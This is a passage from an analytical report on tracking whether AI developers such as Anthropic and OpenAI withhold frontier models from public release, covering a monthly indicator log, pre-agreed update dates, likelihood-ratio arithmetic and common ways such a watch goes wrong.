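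Questions on forecasting platforms could provide an outside check, but only if they describe the same event. A question about whether a developer will "withhold a model" would have resolved as yes in April 2026. One about whether Anthropic will launch any new model in 2027 could resolve as yes because of a trivial upgrade. The standard definition would work as a Metaculus question, with one version for each developer, and an observer could then compare the crowd's forecast with the table.

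### A monthly routine

The observer checks the 20 indicators on the same day each month, records any that have changed, and recalculates each developer's figure. This should take an afternoon, unless Epoch AI has rescored many models.

Each log entry needs the date of the event, the date outsiders learned of it, the source, a saved copy, the group, the ratio, and the developer's figure before and after. Someone who disagrees with the result can then find the entry that led to it.

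The observer should decide in advance what the next dates will mean.

| Date | Check | Change agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2027 | Day 60 of Anthropic's hold | If no better model is public, raise Anthropic to 40% |
| About 10 February | Day 180 for Anthropic's internal Model 2 | An ending, if Anthropic confirmed it as better overall and no public model matches it |
| 23 March | OpenAI's launch gap reaches 126 days | If it has launched nothing better, raise OpenAI to 53% |
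| 4 April | Day 180 for OpenAI's mathematics model | An ending, under the same conditions |
| 29 May | Provisional day 180 of Anthropic's hold | An ending, under the same conditions |
| 4 July | Last day on which a new count can start | Afterwards, consider only counts already running |

The January figure comes from the three flagships that developers withheld in 2026 and whose waits are known: 27, 50 and 63 days. One of the three passed day 60, which gives a rate of 40% under the rule of succession. A hold that leads to an ending must pass day 60, so the ratio is 100% to 40%, or 2.5, which raises Anthropic's odds from 2.4/9 to 6/9. Both steps concern the same hold, but the second ratio measures only what its length adds, so the hold isn't double counted. If Anthropic releases an equal model first, the hold's ratio goes back to 1.

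For OpenAI in March, the observer would replace November's ratio of 0.8 with 4, the lower of the two ratios for a record gap. The higher ratio, 8, would overstate the evidence because a training pause could also explain the gap.

Some dated events belong in the log but should not change the figures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that he could extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". An extension would prolong the pause in training, which is not a sign of internal-only use.

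The observer should retire indicators that keep giving false alarms. If an indicator has appeared in all *k* cases where release continued, the rule of succession limits its likelihood ratio to (*k* + 2)/(*k* + 1), which is 1.2 after four cases. A sensible rule is to retire any indicator with a limit of 1.2 or less, which now removes staff moves and government testing. The observer should keep the old entries for retired indicators, because deleting failures would make the remaining indicators look better than they are.

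An indicator hasn't failed just because it has never appeared. Assessors should remove it only if a developer has actually ended incremental public release and the indicator could have detected this but didn't.

### How a watch goes wrong

Hindsight makes old evidence look clearer than it was. The June executive order now seems an obvious warning of government limits, but when Trump signed it, a careful reader could have taken it as reassurance because it also ruled out mandatory approval of new models. Writing down the ratio that day would have kept a record of that uncertainty.

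The definition of a release delay can shift without anyone noticing. In October, Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The same delay is 105 days if counted from the start of internal use to the release of Fable 5, and 63 days if counted from the announcement. An observer who used the 63-day figure for Mythos Preview but counted the next model's delay from its first internal use could wrongly conclude that delays were growing.

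Companies also manage appearances. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original date for Anthropic's delayed pretraining run and won't see the run begin. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, but it became a headline five weeks later, so a log based on headlines would date it wrongly or count it twice.

The same article argues that Anthropic's warnings tend to fall near launches and financing events, but concedes that it can't prove anyone timed them. The pattern is weaker than it looks because these events were so frequent. Between 1 September and 30 November, Anthropic launched three major models, published its prospectus and listed its shares. A day picked at random from those three months had an 85% chance of falling within ten days of one of these events.

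Companies can also shape official reports for their readers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. The best defence is to give more weight to actions that require a sacrifice from the company, such as withholding a model through several of a rival's launches.

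Even good indicators will produce many false alarms if there are enough of them. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one that month is 88%. An observer who reported every alarm would soon lose readers. Alerts should go out only when the combined figure crosses a level tied to a decision. The security firm would apply for vetted access at 10% and rebuild its software at 50%, so November's evidence justified applying to Anthropic and OpenAI but not rebuilding.
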